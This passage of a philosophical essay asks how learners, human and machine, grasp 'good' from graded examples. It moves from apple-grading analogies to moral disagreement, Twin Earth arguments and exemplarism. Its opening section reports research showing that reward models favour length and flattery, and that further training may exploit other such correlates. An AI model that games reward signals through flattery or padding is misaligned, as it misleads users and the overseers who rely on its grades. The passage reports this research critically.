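Developers also train models on explicit verdicts. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then use the reward model's scores as grades when training a chatbot. Much like the worker with the apples, the reward model is trained on people's verdicts, usually without their reasons.

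*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates superficial features of answers, like length and formatting, and compares how they affect the preferences of reward models and people. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences, so they had learned other things too.

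This can happen because the features are more common in the answers that people chose during training than in those they rejected. People may have chosen a longer answer because it contained more useful information, and the model learned to reward the length. This is the same mistake the worker made about redness. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people's own ratings also favour long answers and flattering ones. In those cases the model has learned correctly from the labels, and the labels are at fault. Correcting a model for one feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because several such features tend to go with quality, and further training may exploit another of them.

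### A seventh apple for networks

Testing a network on new cases like those it was trained on can't show whether it has learned the correlate or the criterion. Delphi scored 92.8 per cent on examples from the same collection as its training data, so any accidental regularities in that data would probably recur in the test. A useful test needs cases where only one of the two is present, like the soft red apple.

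Researchers have run this test many times on reward models. RM-Bench, for example, controls for the style of the answers. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's hardest setting, many reward models chose the better answer barely more often than chance. The language models did much better on a test of the same type, the comparison between your child's seatbelt and your own.

A network that passes has learned to follow the criterion but may not have learned the standard. To test whether it has learned the standard, experimenters have to change the circumstances so that the old criterion no longer serves its purpose, as the cold store did with firmness in apples. They could invent a kind of object, train a network on graded examples and tell it what people use the objects for. They would then describe a change that makes one of the criteria pointless and see whether the network changes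 its grades before it receives any new graded examples. They would need to invent the object because a language model may already have read about storing apples.

None of the network experiments described here ran this test. Guarini's network could not have been tested this way, because it had no input for the purpose of a verdict. With moral cases, the experimenters would also have to decide what information to give the network about the purpose of calling acts good, and people who agree on every label might disagree about that.

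## What can a learner conclude when teachers disagree?

The worker in the apple shed had only one teacher. Most people learn "good" from many teachers, including parents, friends and strangers, who sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same case. What a learner should conclude depends on why the teachers disagree.

### Four explanations of one disagreement

Suppose the grower's sister helps to train the worker. The grower gives the soft red apple (90 per cent red, with a firmness of 25) a 2, and his sister gives it a 4. There are at least four possible explanations:

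- One of them made a mistake. The sister may have misread the tester.
- They weigh the criteria differently. The sister may pack gift baskets and count redness three times as heavily as firmness.
- They compare the apple with different sets of apples. The sister may have learned in an orchard of soft apples, where firmness ran only from 0 to 35, and she may still spread her five grades evenly over that range.
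- There is no single answer. Each of them may just be saying which apples they like.

More grades can separate the first three explanations. Suppose the sister grades the same apple again the next day without recognising it, and then grades a middling apple (50 per cent red, firmness 50) and a firm, pale one (20 per cent red, firmness 85).

| Grader | Soft red apple, next day | Middling apple | Firm, pale apple |
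|---|---|---|---|
| The grower | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The sister, if she misread the tester | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The sister, if she counts redness more | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The sister, if she learned on soft apples | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If she misread the tester, her second grade will match the grower's. If she counts redness more than the grower does, she will rank the soft red apple above the firm, pale one, which he ranks higher. If she learned on soft apples, she will never rank a softer apple above a firmer one, but her grades will tend to be higher than his.

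The fourth explanation is harder to test, because someone who counts redness for the sake of gift baskets and someone who likes red apples could give identical grades. The worker has to find out whether anything could show that one of the teachers is wrong. Asking the customers could show it if both teachers are grading for the same customers, but perhaps nothing could if each teacher is choosing an apple for lunch.

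### Gallie on disputes that never end

People can weigh a concept's criteria differently for centuries and still insist that they are arguing about the same thing. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that this is normal for concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a sport like skittles in which players only bowl at targets, with no points or judges. One team concentrates on speed, and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. At any time one team has the most supporters, who call it the champions. But the supporters of every other team call their own side the true champions, because they think it plays the game best, and they try to win the others over.

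Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. To apply the concept to something is to credit it with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
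6. All sides derive the concept from an original model whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides sustains or improves what the model achieved.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept, and Gallie added the last two to answer the objection that people who disagree might be using one name for two concepts. For example, if one team is trying to be the best at fast bowling and another the best at straight bowling, their supporters could stop arguing over who "the champions" are by using two words. This seems right for the grower and his sister if she is packing baskets, because they have nothing left to dispute once they say "good to eat" and "good in a basket".

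Gallie replied that the supporters have a real dispute if every team developed its style by imitating the same original team, and everyone accepts that the original team played the game as it should be played. That team bowled fast and straight and with spin, so its admirers can disagree about how best to carry on what it did, and two new words would not settle their disagreement. In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) compares such disputes to a fight over the family silver. The Christian right and the Christian left in the United States both claim to be the heirs of a tradition that includes the Bible and the life of Jesus, so neither side will take a new name and leave "Christian" to the other. Evnine reports that Ernest Gellner and John Gray doubted whether anyone could tell an essentially contested concept from a confused one, and he thinks that critics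 like them overlooked the importance of the shared model.

The reply works well for "Christian", but "good" has no obvious original model. Gallie admitted that art has several independent traditions, and that the model for democracy is a vague tradition of revolts and reforms. He thought phrases like "a good husband" were contested too. One person says a man was a good husband, and another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working but has a reservation. They need not have any particular husband or tradition in mind. They may be talking about the same subject because both want to answer a practical question, such as whether his wife was lucky to have married him.

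Gallie denied that any general principle could show which team had done best, but he thought a person could still have a good reason to change sides. Suppose a supporter of the straight bowlers is already half drawn to the fast bowlers, and then sees them give an outstanding performance. It makes him appreciate more fully something he had always admired in the original team, and he changes sides. The same performance impresses firmer supporters of the straight bowlers but doesn't convert them. Gallie conceded that it would not justify the change if the man could stay neutral indefinitely, but he thought people often can't. Medical students, for example, have to start treating patients while their teachers are still arguing. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies Gallie's account to medical educators, who debate what "competence" and "professionalism" are and rarely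 agree.

### Could both speakers be right?

Different comparison sets are easier to study than different weightings, because experimenters can control what each speaker has seen. *Could both be right?* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2017) used pairs of Sesame Street puppets and purple cylinders called pimwits, like the objects in Barner and Snedeker's study of "tall". Each puppet first looked at some pimwits in its own classroom. Both then came out and saw one more pimwit, of medium height. One puppet said it was tall and the other said it wasn't, and they also disagreed about whether it was pretty and whether it was spotted. The participants, who could see all the pimwits, said whether each puppet was wrong or "could be right".

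| Participants | What the puppets had seen | "Tall": both could be right | "Pretty": both could be right | "Spotted": both could be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 adults | Different pimwits | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 33 adults | The same pimwits | 56% | Almost always | Seldom |
| 24 children aged 8 to 9½ | The same pimwits | 38% | 67% | 1% |

Two puppets disagreed about whether a pimwit was tall. When one had seen only short pimwits and the other only tall ones, every adult accepted both judgments. When the puppets had seen the same pimwits, just over half of the adults accepted both, although all of them thought the pimwit was tall. Foushee and Srinivasan suggest that the adults who accepted both knew "tall" has no definite cut-off. For "pretty", what the puppets had seen made almost no difference, and adults often attributed the disagreements to the puppets' opinions.

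Philosophers call a disagreement faultless if two people contradict each other and neither seems to have made a mistake. It is hard to see how this is possible. If the pimwit is pretty, the puppet who denied it was wrong, and if it isn't, the other puppet was wrong. So one of them seems to have been wrong, even if nobody can say which. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, Wright calls this argument the Simple Deduction. He argues that relativism, on which claims are true only relative to a standpoint, does not give us what we ordinarily mean by a faultless disagreement. He thinks we can do better by accepting that truth may consist in different things in different subjects.

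Disagreement about "tall" need not raise this puzzle. If one puppet means "tall compared with the short pimwits" and the other means "tall compared with the tall ones", they don't contradict each other. A learner can therefore accept both verdicts and still believe that each comparison has a correct answer.

Young children seldom accepted both verdicts, even when the puppets had seen different pimwits. Foushee and Srinivasan tested 71 children aged four to nine and a half on that version, and most sided with the puppet that shared their own opinion. Foushee and Srinivasan (2017) reported in a poster that the younger groups were no more willing to accept both verdicts on "pretty" than on "spotted". Children did not answer much like adults until they were eight or nine. Four-year-olds can set their own cut-off for "tall" based on the objects in front of them, so children seem to learn how to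 use the word years before they allow for what another speaker has seen.

Children did better on an easier task. In *Contextual Restriction and Faultless Disagreement about Generics across Development*, Vasil, Campos and colleagues told children about imaginary animals that were mostly striped on some islands and mostly spotted on another. One speaker's poster described the animals as striped, and another's as spotted. Even five- and six-year-olds were more likely to say that both speakers could be right when the posters were about different islands than when they were about the same one. But the experimenters had told the children which place each poster was about and checked that they understood. Parents who disagree about whether a child has been good rarely explain which children they are comparing her with.

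A learner can also use a disagreement to learn about the case itself. *Children use disagreement to infer what happened* (Amemiya, Heyman and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which children heard one person call a hidden object pink and another call it orange. From the age of about nine or ten, children tended to infer that the object's colour was between the two. Similarly, if two teachers who usually agree give an apple different grades, the apple may be borderline.

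None of these experiments tested "good". Foushee and Srinivasan point out that adults may readily say "good" is subjective, yet everyone has argued about whether a film is good. People who say both speakers could be right may not act as if they believe it.

### Agreement as evidence

One way to find out whether a question has a single answer is to see how many people agree about it. Foushee and Srinivasan (2018), in *Faultless disagreement judgments track adults’ estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs*, asked adults to estimate, for example, how many people out of 100 would call a particular shirt pretty. These estimates were related to the adults' judgements about whether two people who disagreed could both be right, but the relation was weaker for value adjectives such as "pretty". A person may think nearly everyone would find a shirt pretty without thinking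 that someone who disagrees is wrong.

People seem to treat consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true and not just true for some people, as Ayars and Nichols (2020) found in *Rational learners and metaethics*. Ayars and Nichols think this is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose ten teachers each say whether an act is wrong.

- If there is a single answer, and each teacher independently gets it right nine times out of ten, all ten will agree about 35 per cent of the time. They will split evenly only about once in 670 times.
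- If there is no single answer, and each teacher is as likely to say yes as no, they will all agree only once in 512 times. They will split evenly about 25 per cent of the time.

If the teachers all agreed, the evidence would therefore favour there being a single answer by about 180 to 1. If they split evenly, it would be about 165 to 1 against there being a single answer.

In real life the odds are usually much weaker. If nine of the teachers learned their opinion from the tenth, their agreement is very little evidence. People can also agree because they share a taste, such as the liking for sugar that nearly everyone has. In *Simulating Metaethics*, Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) likewise observe that Nichols's defence of this way of reasoning depends on several substantive assumptions.

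Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated populations in which unanimity could arise without any fact for people to agree about. Each population's 1,000 members started with random opinions on a yes-or-no question. Universalists, who thought the question had a single answer, adopted an opinion if they estimated that at least 70 per cent of people held it. Relativists kept their own opinions. Members could switch between the two outlooks as they saw more or less agreement around them. A population that began with only universalists soon became unanimous unless opinion was almost evenly divided at the start, while one that began with only relativists did so only if opinion was already lopsided.

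Nothing in the simulation made either opinion correct. A newcomer who took people's agreement as evidence of a single correct answer would be misled, because they had come to agree by assuming there was one.

*A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement* (Gustafsson and Peterson, 2010) found that people in its model quickly reached a consensus if moral facts had even a slight influence on their opinions. Since people still disagree about ethics, this suggests that moral facts have no such influence. But that argument is weaker if copying alone can make a population unanimous or leave it divided, because the result may then depend heavily on how the simulated people respond to one another.

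A learner who decides that a question has no single answer can still reject some answers. Ayars and Nichols found that people who rejected universal truth still tended to regard highly unusual views as mistaken. In an example from Sytsma and colleagues, 49 per cent of people say it is summer, 49 per cent say it is winter and 2 per cent say it is autumn. The two large groups may live in different hemispheres, but the small group should probably reconsider.

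In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues offer a different explanation of why people link consensus with universal truth. They suggest that someone who says only one side can be correct is signalling that they won't tolerate disagreement. Sending this signal is safer when nearly everybody shares their opinion, because there are more allies to please and fewer opponents to offend.

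In one of their studies, published in 2024, each of 352 Americans considered a moral issue and said honestly whether people who disagreed about it could both be correct. They then answered again to impress someone who agreed with them about the issue, and again to impress someone who disagreed. They were more likely to say that both sides could be correct when trying to impress an opponent than when answering honestly, and less likely when trying to impress an ally.

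This shows that people know which answer suits which audience, but not that they normally choose their answers that way. In a further study, Moss and colleagues told some of 1,094 people that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers. This made no detectable difference to how people answered. Moss and colleagues suspect that people didn't care enough about an anonymous stranger's opinion. They may be right, but for now Ayars and Nichols have the better-supported explanation of the effect of consensus. Both explanations depend on people's answers to questions about who can be correct, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether ordinary people understand such questions as researchers intend.

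### What averaging loses

A learner with several teachers can combine their grades, which works well if the teachers disagree because they make random errors. Francis Galton found at a county fair that the median of many guesses at the weight of an ox was more accurate than the individual guesses were on average. But *Supergrading* (Morreau, 2019) shows that when graders have different standards, taking the middle grade can waste information.

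Morreau imagines three people who can only call an ox "heavy" or "light". Their cutoffs for "heavy" are 1,000, 750 and 500 kilograms, and each always applies their own cutoff correctly. The table shows how they would grade four oxen.

| Weight of ox (kg) | Line at 1,000 | Line at 750 | Line at 500 | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,125 | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| 875 | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
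| 625 | Light | Light | Heavy | Light |
| 375 | Light | Light | Light | Light |

Each person can sort the oxen into only two groups, and the middle grade also gives only two. But each ox has a different combination of grades, and the combinations put all four in the correct order. Morreau calls these combinations supergrades. A learner can use them knowing only that each person ranks "heavy" above "light", without knowing where anyone draws the line.

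Morreau compares this group with three more able graders, who can each sort the same oxen into three categories. All three have the same standards, and none can reliably tell the two heaviest oxen apart. They therefore do no better together than alone and would have to guess which ox was heaviest, whereas the less able but more diverse group would pick it out every time.

The sister who learned on soft apples could help the worker in the same way. She gives a 5 to every apple with a firmness above 28, so she can't separate the middling apple from the firm, pale one, but the grower can. He gives a 2 to every apple with a firmness from 21 to 40, while she distinguishes 25 from 35. The worker can sort the apples more finely with both sets of grades than with either alone.

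Morreau's result assumes that the graders are accurate by their own standards and all measure the same thing. Under those conditions, taking an ordinary average does little harm. For example, if we score "heavy" as 1 and "light" as 0, the four oxen get different averages that put them in the right order.

The average is less useful if the sister counts redness more heavily than the grower does. The soft red apple then gets a 2 from him and a 4 from her, while the middling apple gets a 3 from both. Both apples average 3, which hides the teachers' disagreement about the soft red one. Supergrading can't rank the two apples either, because the grower prefers the middling one and his sister prefers the soft red one. But if the worker keeps their grades separate, he can put the soft red apple in a gift basket and sell the middling one to someone who likes a crunchier apple.

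## Do people taught with different examples mean the same by "good"?

The grower and his sister can at least ask each other what they were grading for. People who grew up in different societies may have learned "good" from examples that hardly overlap. If so, it is unclear whether they disagree about what is good or mean different things by the word.

### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle. The islanders apply it to people who are bold and burly and have collected more scalps than average. They find his choices odd but understand him, because they know he is commending the people he calls good.

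Hare used the story to argue against the view that "good" names a quality, as "red" does. The missionary and the islanders seem to disagree. But if the islanders' word meant something like "having many scalps" and the missionary's meant something like "doing no murder", both could be right, and they would only be using the word in different senses. Hare concluded that both sides use the word to commend, and that this use is the main part of its meaning. Each side's examples affected only which people it commends.

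Hare made this easier by assuming that the grammar book was right. A real visitor would have to work out which of the islanders' words to translate as "good". If they applied a word only to burly men with scalps, "brave" or "formidable" might be a better guess. Hare could answer that the visitor should watch how they use the word when they choose leaders and bring up children. That is sensible advice, but it makes being used to commend a test for translating a word as "good", so we can't then claim to have learned from the story that the word is used that way.

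It is also unclear what kind of disagreement this is. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci, 2021) distinguishes disagreement in content, where two people's beliefs can't both be true, from disagreement about what to do and about how to use words. The missionary and the islanders certainly disagree about what to do, since he wants children to grow up gentle and they want them to grow up fierce. Showing that one side has a false belief takes a further argument.

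### Samples of water

A rival approach starts from words such as "water" and "gold". Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, two American philosophers, argued that people attach such words to samples, so "gold" refers to whatever is the same element as the stuff people point to when they explain the word. For thousands of years nobody knew what distinguished gold from other elements, and people believed false things about it, but they were still talking about gold. A speaker doesn't even have to recognise what a word refers to. Putnam was bad at recognising elms, but he could talk about them because other people in his community could pick them out.

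Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and runs from its taps. XYZ looks like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam held that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. Someone on Earth who says "water is H₂O" and someone on Twin Earth who says "water is not H₂O" are therefore both right.

If "good" works like this, graded examples are samples, and a learner can mean the right thing without having found the right rule. A jeweller's apprentice who learned "gold" from nine gold rings and a brass one presumably means gold, and can later discover that the brass ring was a mistake. A child whose parents call a few bad acts good could still be talking about goodness. But people whose samples had a different nature would mean something else by "good".

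Richard Boyd developed this idea for ethics in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thought moral goodness was a cluster of things that meet human needs. According to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024), the cluster includes love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, physical recreation, and intellectual and artistic appreciation. Boyd called it homeostatic because these goods tend to support one another. Friends help a person stay healthy, for example, and a healthy person finds it easier to keep friends.

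On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Suppose people in a slave-owning society call slavery good. If they can notice what it does to the slaves' health, families and control over their lives, and this gradually changes what they call good, then the cluster of human goods is regulating their use of the word. They were talking about goodness all along and had a false belief about it. Boyd blamed self-interest and other biases for past errors of this kind.

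### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered Boyd with a planet of their own. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to assess acts, people and institutions. They normally act on these judgements, and they give them special importance when deciding what to do. The objection, as Väyrynen sets it out in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, goes roughly like this:

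1. Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "good" responds to whether an act produces the most happiness overall.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, it responds to whether a person could will that everyone act that way, as Kant required.
3. If a word refers to the property that regulates its use, the two planets' words refer to different properties.
4. So if an earthling says that killing one innocent person to save many is good, and a twin says that it isn't, they do not contradict each other.
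5. But they do seem to contradict each other.
6. So "good" does not refer to whatever property regulates its use.

Dogramaci doubts the fifth step, which is Hare's observation about the missionary again. He is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but he has no firm intuition about whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed over whether it is "permissible" to remove the heart of a human sacrifice. He notes that many people apparently see no real disagreement in such cases.

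Dogramaci also welcomes the result that Horgan and Timmons thought was absurd. The philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution could have given us countless other moral outlooks, so if moral truth is independent of our attitudes, we would need extraordinary luck to have ended up with the right one. Dogramaci replies that creatures with those outlooks might have had different concepts, in which case their beliefs would not contradict ours and we would not have needed such luck to be right.

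Intuitions about remote societies are unreliable, but that would be little comfort to someone who worries that her upbringing gave her bad values. She wants to know whether to go on living as she does. Learning that her word "good" refers to something her teachers reliably praised would hardly reassure her.

Väyrynen thinks that Boyd's theory survives even if the intuition is sound, because critics have overlooked one of its requirements. The causal link between a property and a word must give speakers enough access to the property for their beliefs about it to improve. So we have to ask whether people on the two planets would converge if they went on reasoning without bias or bad luck. If they would, either on one planet's view or on a third, they were very probably referring to the same property from the start, which is what the intuition requires.

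If the two planets went on diverging, at most one would be getting closer to the truth about goodness, and we would need to explain why the other was not. Its people might use the word for a different purpose, have started with too many false beliefs, or use unreliable methods for learning about goodness. Väyrynen argues that once we spell out any of these explanations, it is no longer clear that the two planets' words refer to the same thing. Boyd himself allowed that if two communities developed incompatible ways of flourishing, "good" might refer partly to each.

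This reply is stronger than it may look, because people on both moral planets constantly meet acts that produce happiness and acts that everyone could perform, whereas nobody on Putnam's Earth has ever come across XYZ. Many acts are of both kinds, so the two groups' verdicts should overlap a good deal. The reply's drawback is that whether two people mean the same by "good" now depends on what conclusions their reasoning would eventually reach, which neither of them can know while they are arguing.

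In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub imagines a harder case, a community whose moral code centres on preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members use moral words for the same purposes as we do, but they may have very few true moral beliefs to improve on. Boyd would then have to conclude that their words refer to something else or to nothing. Golub has a strong intuition that they disagree with us, though he admits he can say little to persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

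Golub also objects to Boyd's claim that extraterrestrials with no morality of their own could work out what "good" refers to. Boyd thought they could find the property that best explained what people achieve by using the word. Golub replies that the extraterrestrials could not tell which results were achievements without judging which goals were worth pursuing.

### Can a shared role fix the reference?

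Perhaps "good" refers to the same thing on both planets because people on both use it to guide choices and to criticise one another. On this view, which philosophers call referential stability, any concept with that practical role necessarily refers to the same property. This would explain why the twin contradicts the earthling. It also goes further than Hare did, because it implies that one of them has a false belief about that property.

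*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* gives a different reason to doubt causal theories such as Boyd's. Suppose someone secretly moves a man from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth. On a causal theory, he may eventually use the one word "water" for two concepts. If he reasons that there is water in this lake and was water in a lake he remembers, so there is water in both, his conclusion won't follow, and he can't discover this by thinking about it. The same could happen if he moved to a planet where "ought" has its usual role but its use depends on a different property. A causal theory would then threaten ordinary moral reasoning too. A woman who had emigrated, and who combined something her grandmother taught her with something she learned from her new neighbours, might be committing a fallacy she couldn't notice.

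It is still hard to see how one property could underlie very different uses of a word. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, suggests that we should use moral theory, not science, to determine which things are of the same moral kind. Suppose that one community praises people for sharing food with strangers and another praises them for leaving strangers alone. A psychologist might find nothing important in common between the two practices, but a moral theorist might see both as ways of showing respect, in which case both communities could mean the same by "good".

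The drawback is that nobody can use this test without first taking a view about what is good. Golub accepts this. He thinks that what "good" refers to is partly a moral question, and that people share the concept if they give it the same practical role. As part of their dispute about how to live, the missionary could then argue that everyone's word "good" refers to something gentle people have, and the islanders that it refers to something fierce people have.

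In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asked what rules out two communities whose words have the same role but apply to different things. If such communities could exist, each one's verdicts might be true in its own terms, and realists, who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes, would find it hard to claim that reality favours our way of living over theirs. Eklund suggested that the best way to rule out such communities is to accept something like referential stability. But its defenders still have to explain how a word's role determines which property it refers to. People use "good" to decide, advise and blame, and they can do all three whether they care most about happiness or about what everyone could will.

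### When two vocabularies conflict

Suppose the role does not fix the reference, and the two planets' words refer to different properties. Street thought that a theory with this result wasn't realism, because neither side could properly accuse the other of a mistake. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, replied that Street's conclusion does not follow. People on Twin Earth use "water" for something else, but nobody concludes that facts about water depend on our minds. He makes the same reply to Street in *Good as Usual* (2025).

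Williamson imagines a leopard chasing an impala. If we put their attitudes into words, the leopard judges that a catch would be good and the impala judges that it would be bad. Both are right, and neither has to think the other mistaken. The properties they have in mind are parochial, meaning only of local interest, but whether a meal will nourish a leopard does not depend on what anyone thinks. The same can be true of two opposing armies judging a victory. If communities use "good" for different parochial properties, Williamson says, there is "just an illusion of disagreement for the unwary". He leaves room for moral judgements meant for everybody, but thinks they may play a smaller part in life than philosophers assume.

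Unlike the leopard and the impala, the missionary and the islanders may have to decide together whether the raids should continue. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts what Williamson says about truth and reference but argues that it doesn't address this practical problem. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all the facts in both vocabularies and find that she ought to kill one person to save five but "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" stands for the other planet's word. She can't do both, and an expert on meaning could tell her what each word refers to but not which one to follow.

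It doesn't help to point out that she ought to do what she ought to do, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. Nor would it help if one of the properties were more natural, meaning that it marked a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because its members like food containing a certain chemical element, but this would not show that they have better taste.

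Someone might insist that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether this settling is a matter of fact. If it is, settling has a twin version, and the visitor must choose between the two. If it isn't, she settles the question by forming an intention or a commitment, not by learning anything. This is close to Hare's view that "good" does something besides conveying information. Clarke-Doane's question is whether to do what we already know to be good, which differs from Moore's question of whether pleasant things are good.

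The argument would apply even if everyone shared one vocabulary, since we can ask what to do about any fact. So the problem it raises isn't specific to people who learned from different examples. But it shows that the missionary and the islanders could find out exactly what their words referred to and still have their quarrel.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to know what is good in order to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child struggling in a river can decide to help once she knows that he is in danger and that she can reach him, without first working out that helping would be good. That seems right for most people, but someone whose teachers had praised only loyalty to her own family might know both facts and walk on. Hearing that it would be good to help could at least make her ask why.

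### A person like that

In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea of samples to people. She proposed that a good person is a person like that, just as gold is stuff like that. For a good person, "that" refers to what she calls an exemplar, someone such as Francis of Assisi, Confucius or Jesus. She says we pick out exemplars by admiring them, without needing a description of what makes them good. She defines other moral terms by reference to exemplars. For example, a virtue is a trait we admire in an exemplar, and a good state of affairs is one that exemplars aim at.

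Stories and psychological research can show later which traits matter. Someone who admires Francis might think that his poverty made him good, then decide that it was his care for other people. She would have been talking about good people all along, even while her description of them was wrong. This makes the theory attractive as an account of learning from graded examples, since it implies that the worker in the apple shed could mean the right thing before he knew which features mattered.

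However, a learner has to know in what respect other people should be "like that". Francis, Confucius and Jesus were all men with devoted followers. We can use chemistry to find out which of gold's properties are fundamental, but Zagzebski accepts that observation alone can't determine which of a person's properties are deep and important. Something other than pointing must therefore rule out being a man with followers as the relevant similarity, and a moral judgement is the obvious candidate.

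The samples may not share a single nature either. Zagzebski cites research by the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggests three distinct types of exemplar: just, brave and caring. "Good person" might then be like "jade", which people apply to two different minerals. A child who learned the phrase from stories about brave soldiers and one who learned it from stories about caring nurses could be referring to different kinds of person.

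### Admiring the wrong people

Stueber (2023) points out in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective* that many Germans admired Hitler. If a good person were someone like the people one admires, a young Nazi could have pointed at Hitler and correctly called him good. Zagzebski avoids this conclusion by trusting admiration only when it survives reflection and criticism by others. She adds that we have no better guarantee that our sight or memory is reliable. According to Stueber, she also appeals in her 2017 book to the fact that most people see Hitler as a monster, and argues that we admire people less when we learn that they acted mainly from selfish motives.

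Stueber thinks this expects too much of reflection, because people tend to trust their own group. Committed Nazis would not have counted most of the world among their trusted critics. He also doubts that we can use admiration to identify which excellences are moral. When he was growing up in Germany in the 1970s, every boy admired the footballer Gerd Müller, who deserved admiration as a striker. That gave the boys a reason to imitate Müller in the playground, but no obligation to become footballers. If we reply that only moral admiration counts, we must already know what is moral. Kant similarly objected that we cannot derive morality from examples, because we must first judge each example by moral principles to see whether it is fit to be a model.

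Zagzebski could deny that reflection therefore brings back the standard that pointing was meant to replace. When we learn that a hero acted for money, our admiration may fade without our consulting a principle that good people are unselfish. We can also correct isolated mistakes by comparing our admiration for one person with our admiration for others. For example, someone who admires ten kind people and one charming fraud has enough good samples to detect the fraud.

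The same method fails for someone whose samples are mostly tyrants, because a gentle person will seem like the odd one out. If we say his admiration is wrong even after he has reflected, we are judging it by some other standard. Zagzebski allows that a community could choose its exemplars so badly that "even its concept of the good is mistaken". She contrasts this with pointing at a liquid, where there is nothing to get right. But if a choice of exemplars can be right or wrong, pointing at them is not what makes it so. Exemplarism can explain how people use "good person" before they can say what makes someone good, but it still needs a standard for choosing the samples.

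It may not describe how children begin, either. Stueber cites research suggesting that they first focus on what people must do and only later understand admirable acts that go beyond duty.

### A false belief or a different concept?

A girl on Hare's island might only ever have heard people with many scalps called good. On Hare's view, she has still learned the main meaning of the word, because she knows that it is used to commend people. If the missionary persuades her to admire gentleness, she will change her principles but still use the word with the same main meaning.

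On Boyd's theory, as Väyrynen defends it, whether she and the missionary mean the same by "good" depends on how she and her neighbours would respond to more experience. They may praise scalp collectors because raids have kept the village safe. If years of peace would persuade them that they can be safer and healthier and have more friends without raiding, she has a false belief about the same goodness the missionary is talking about. If nothing they could learn would bring them closer to that view, she probably has a different concept.

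If the practical role of "good" fixes its reference, and the missionary is right about what is good, the islander has a false belief, whatever her neighbours would go on to think. If her word is parochial in Williamson's sense, her belief could be true, but it would be about something that matters only on the island. On Zagzebski's theory, the answer depends on whom the islanders admire. A few bad exemplars among many good ones would leave her with false beliefs about good people, but if her village chose nearly all its exemplars badly, she could end up with a mistaken concept.

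The difference affects how someone could change her mind. Evidence could correct a false belief by showing her that she was wrong about what she was trying to talk about. But if she has a different concept, she may have made no mistake in her own terms, and the missionary would have to persuade her to guide her life by his concept instead.

Most people who learn from skewed examples are not in her position. Suppose a boy in an ordinary town hears his parents call only rich people good. He means to use the word as everyone else does, and he can rely on other speakers as Putnam relied on people who could recognize elms. According to theories that explain reference by samples, by causal regulation or by a shared role, he therefore has a false belief about goodness rather than a private concept. These theories give different answers only when his whole community has learned from the same skewed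 examples, so that nobody else's use of the word could correct his.

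## What is it to grasp a standard rather than label cases correctly?

The boy who has only ever heard people praise the rich may mean the right thing by "good" and still grasp it poorly. A headteacher's new assistant has a much better record. The headteacher has settled a thousand quarrels in his school, and everyone trusts his judgement of who behaved well or badly. The assistant reads the files, writes down her verdict on each case before she looks at his, and matches him every time.

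She may have reached her verdicts as the head did, or noticed descriptive features that tend to go with his verdicts, or learned to predict him, as some people can predict which films their spouse will like. Her record would look the same in each case. If she relies only on those features, she will eventually go wrong, like the worker who graded apples by redness. Some philosophers think she could lack something important even if she matched the head's verdicts forever, but they disagree about what.

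### Does she have to care?

Hare holds that calling an act good is commending it, and the assistant may not be commending anything. When she writes that it was good of a boy to own up, she may mean only that the head, or people in general, would call it good, which would be Hare's "inverted commas" use again. *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (Lenman, 1999) describes such a judgement as in effect a sociological claim. A person could make such claims very accurately about a morality she despised.

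Hare dealt similarly with people who say they ought to do something but don't try to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first explanation was that either they were psychologically unable to try or they were using "ought" without its full prescriptive force.

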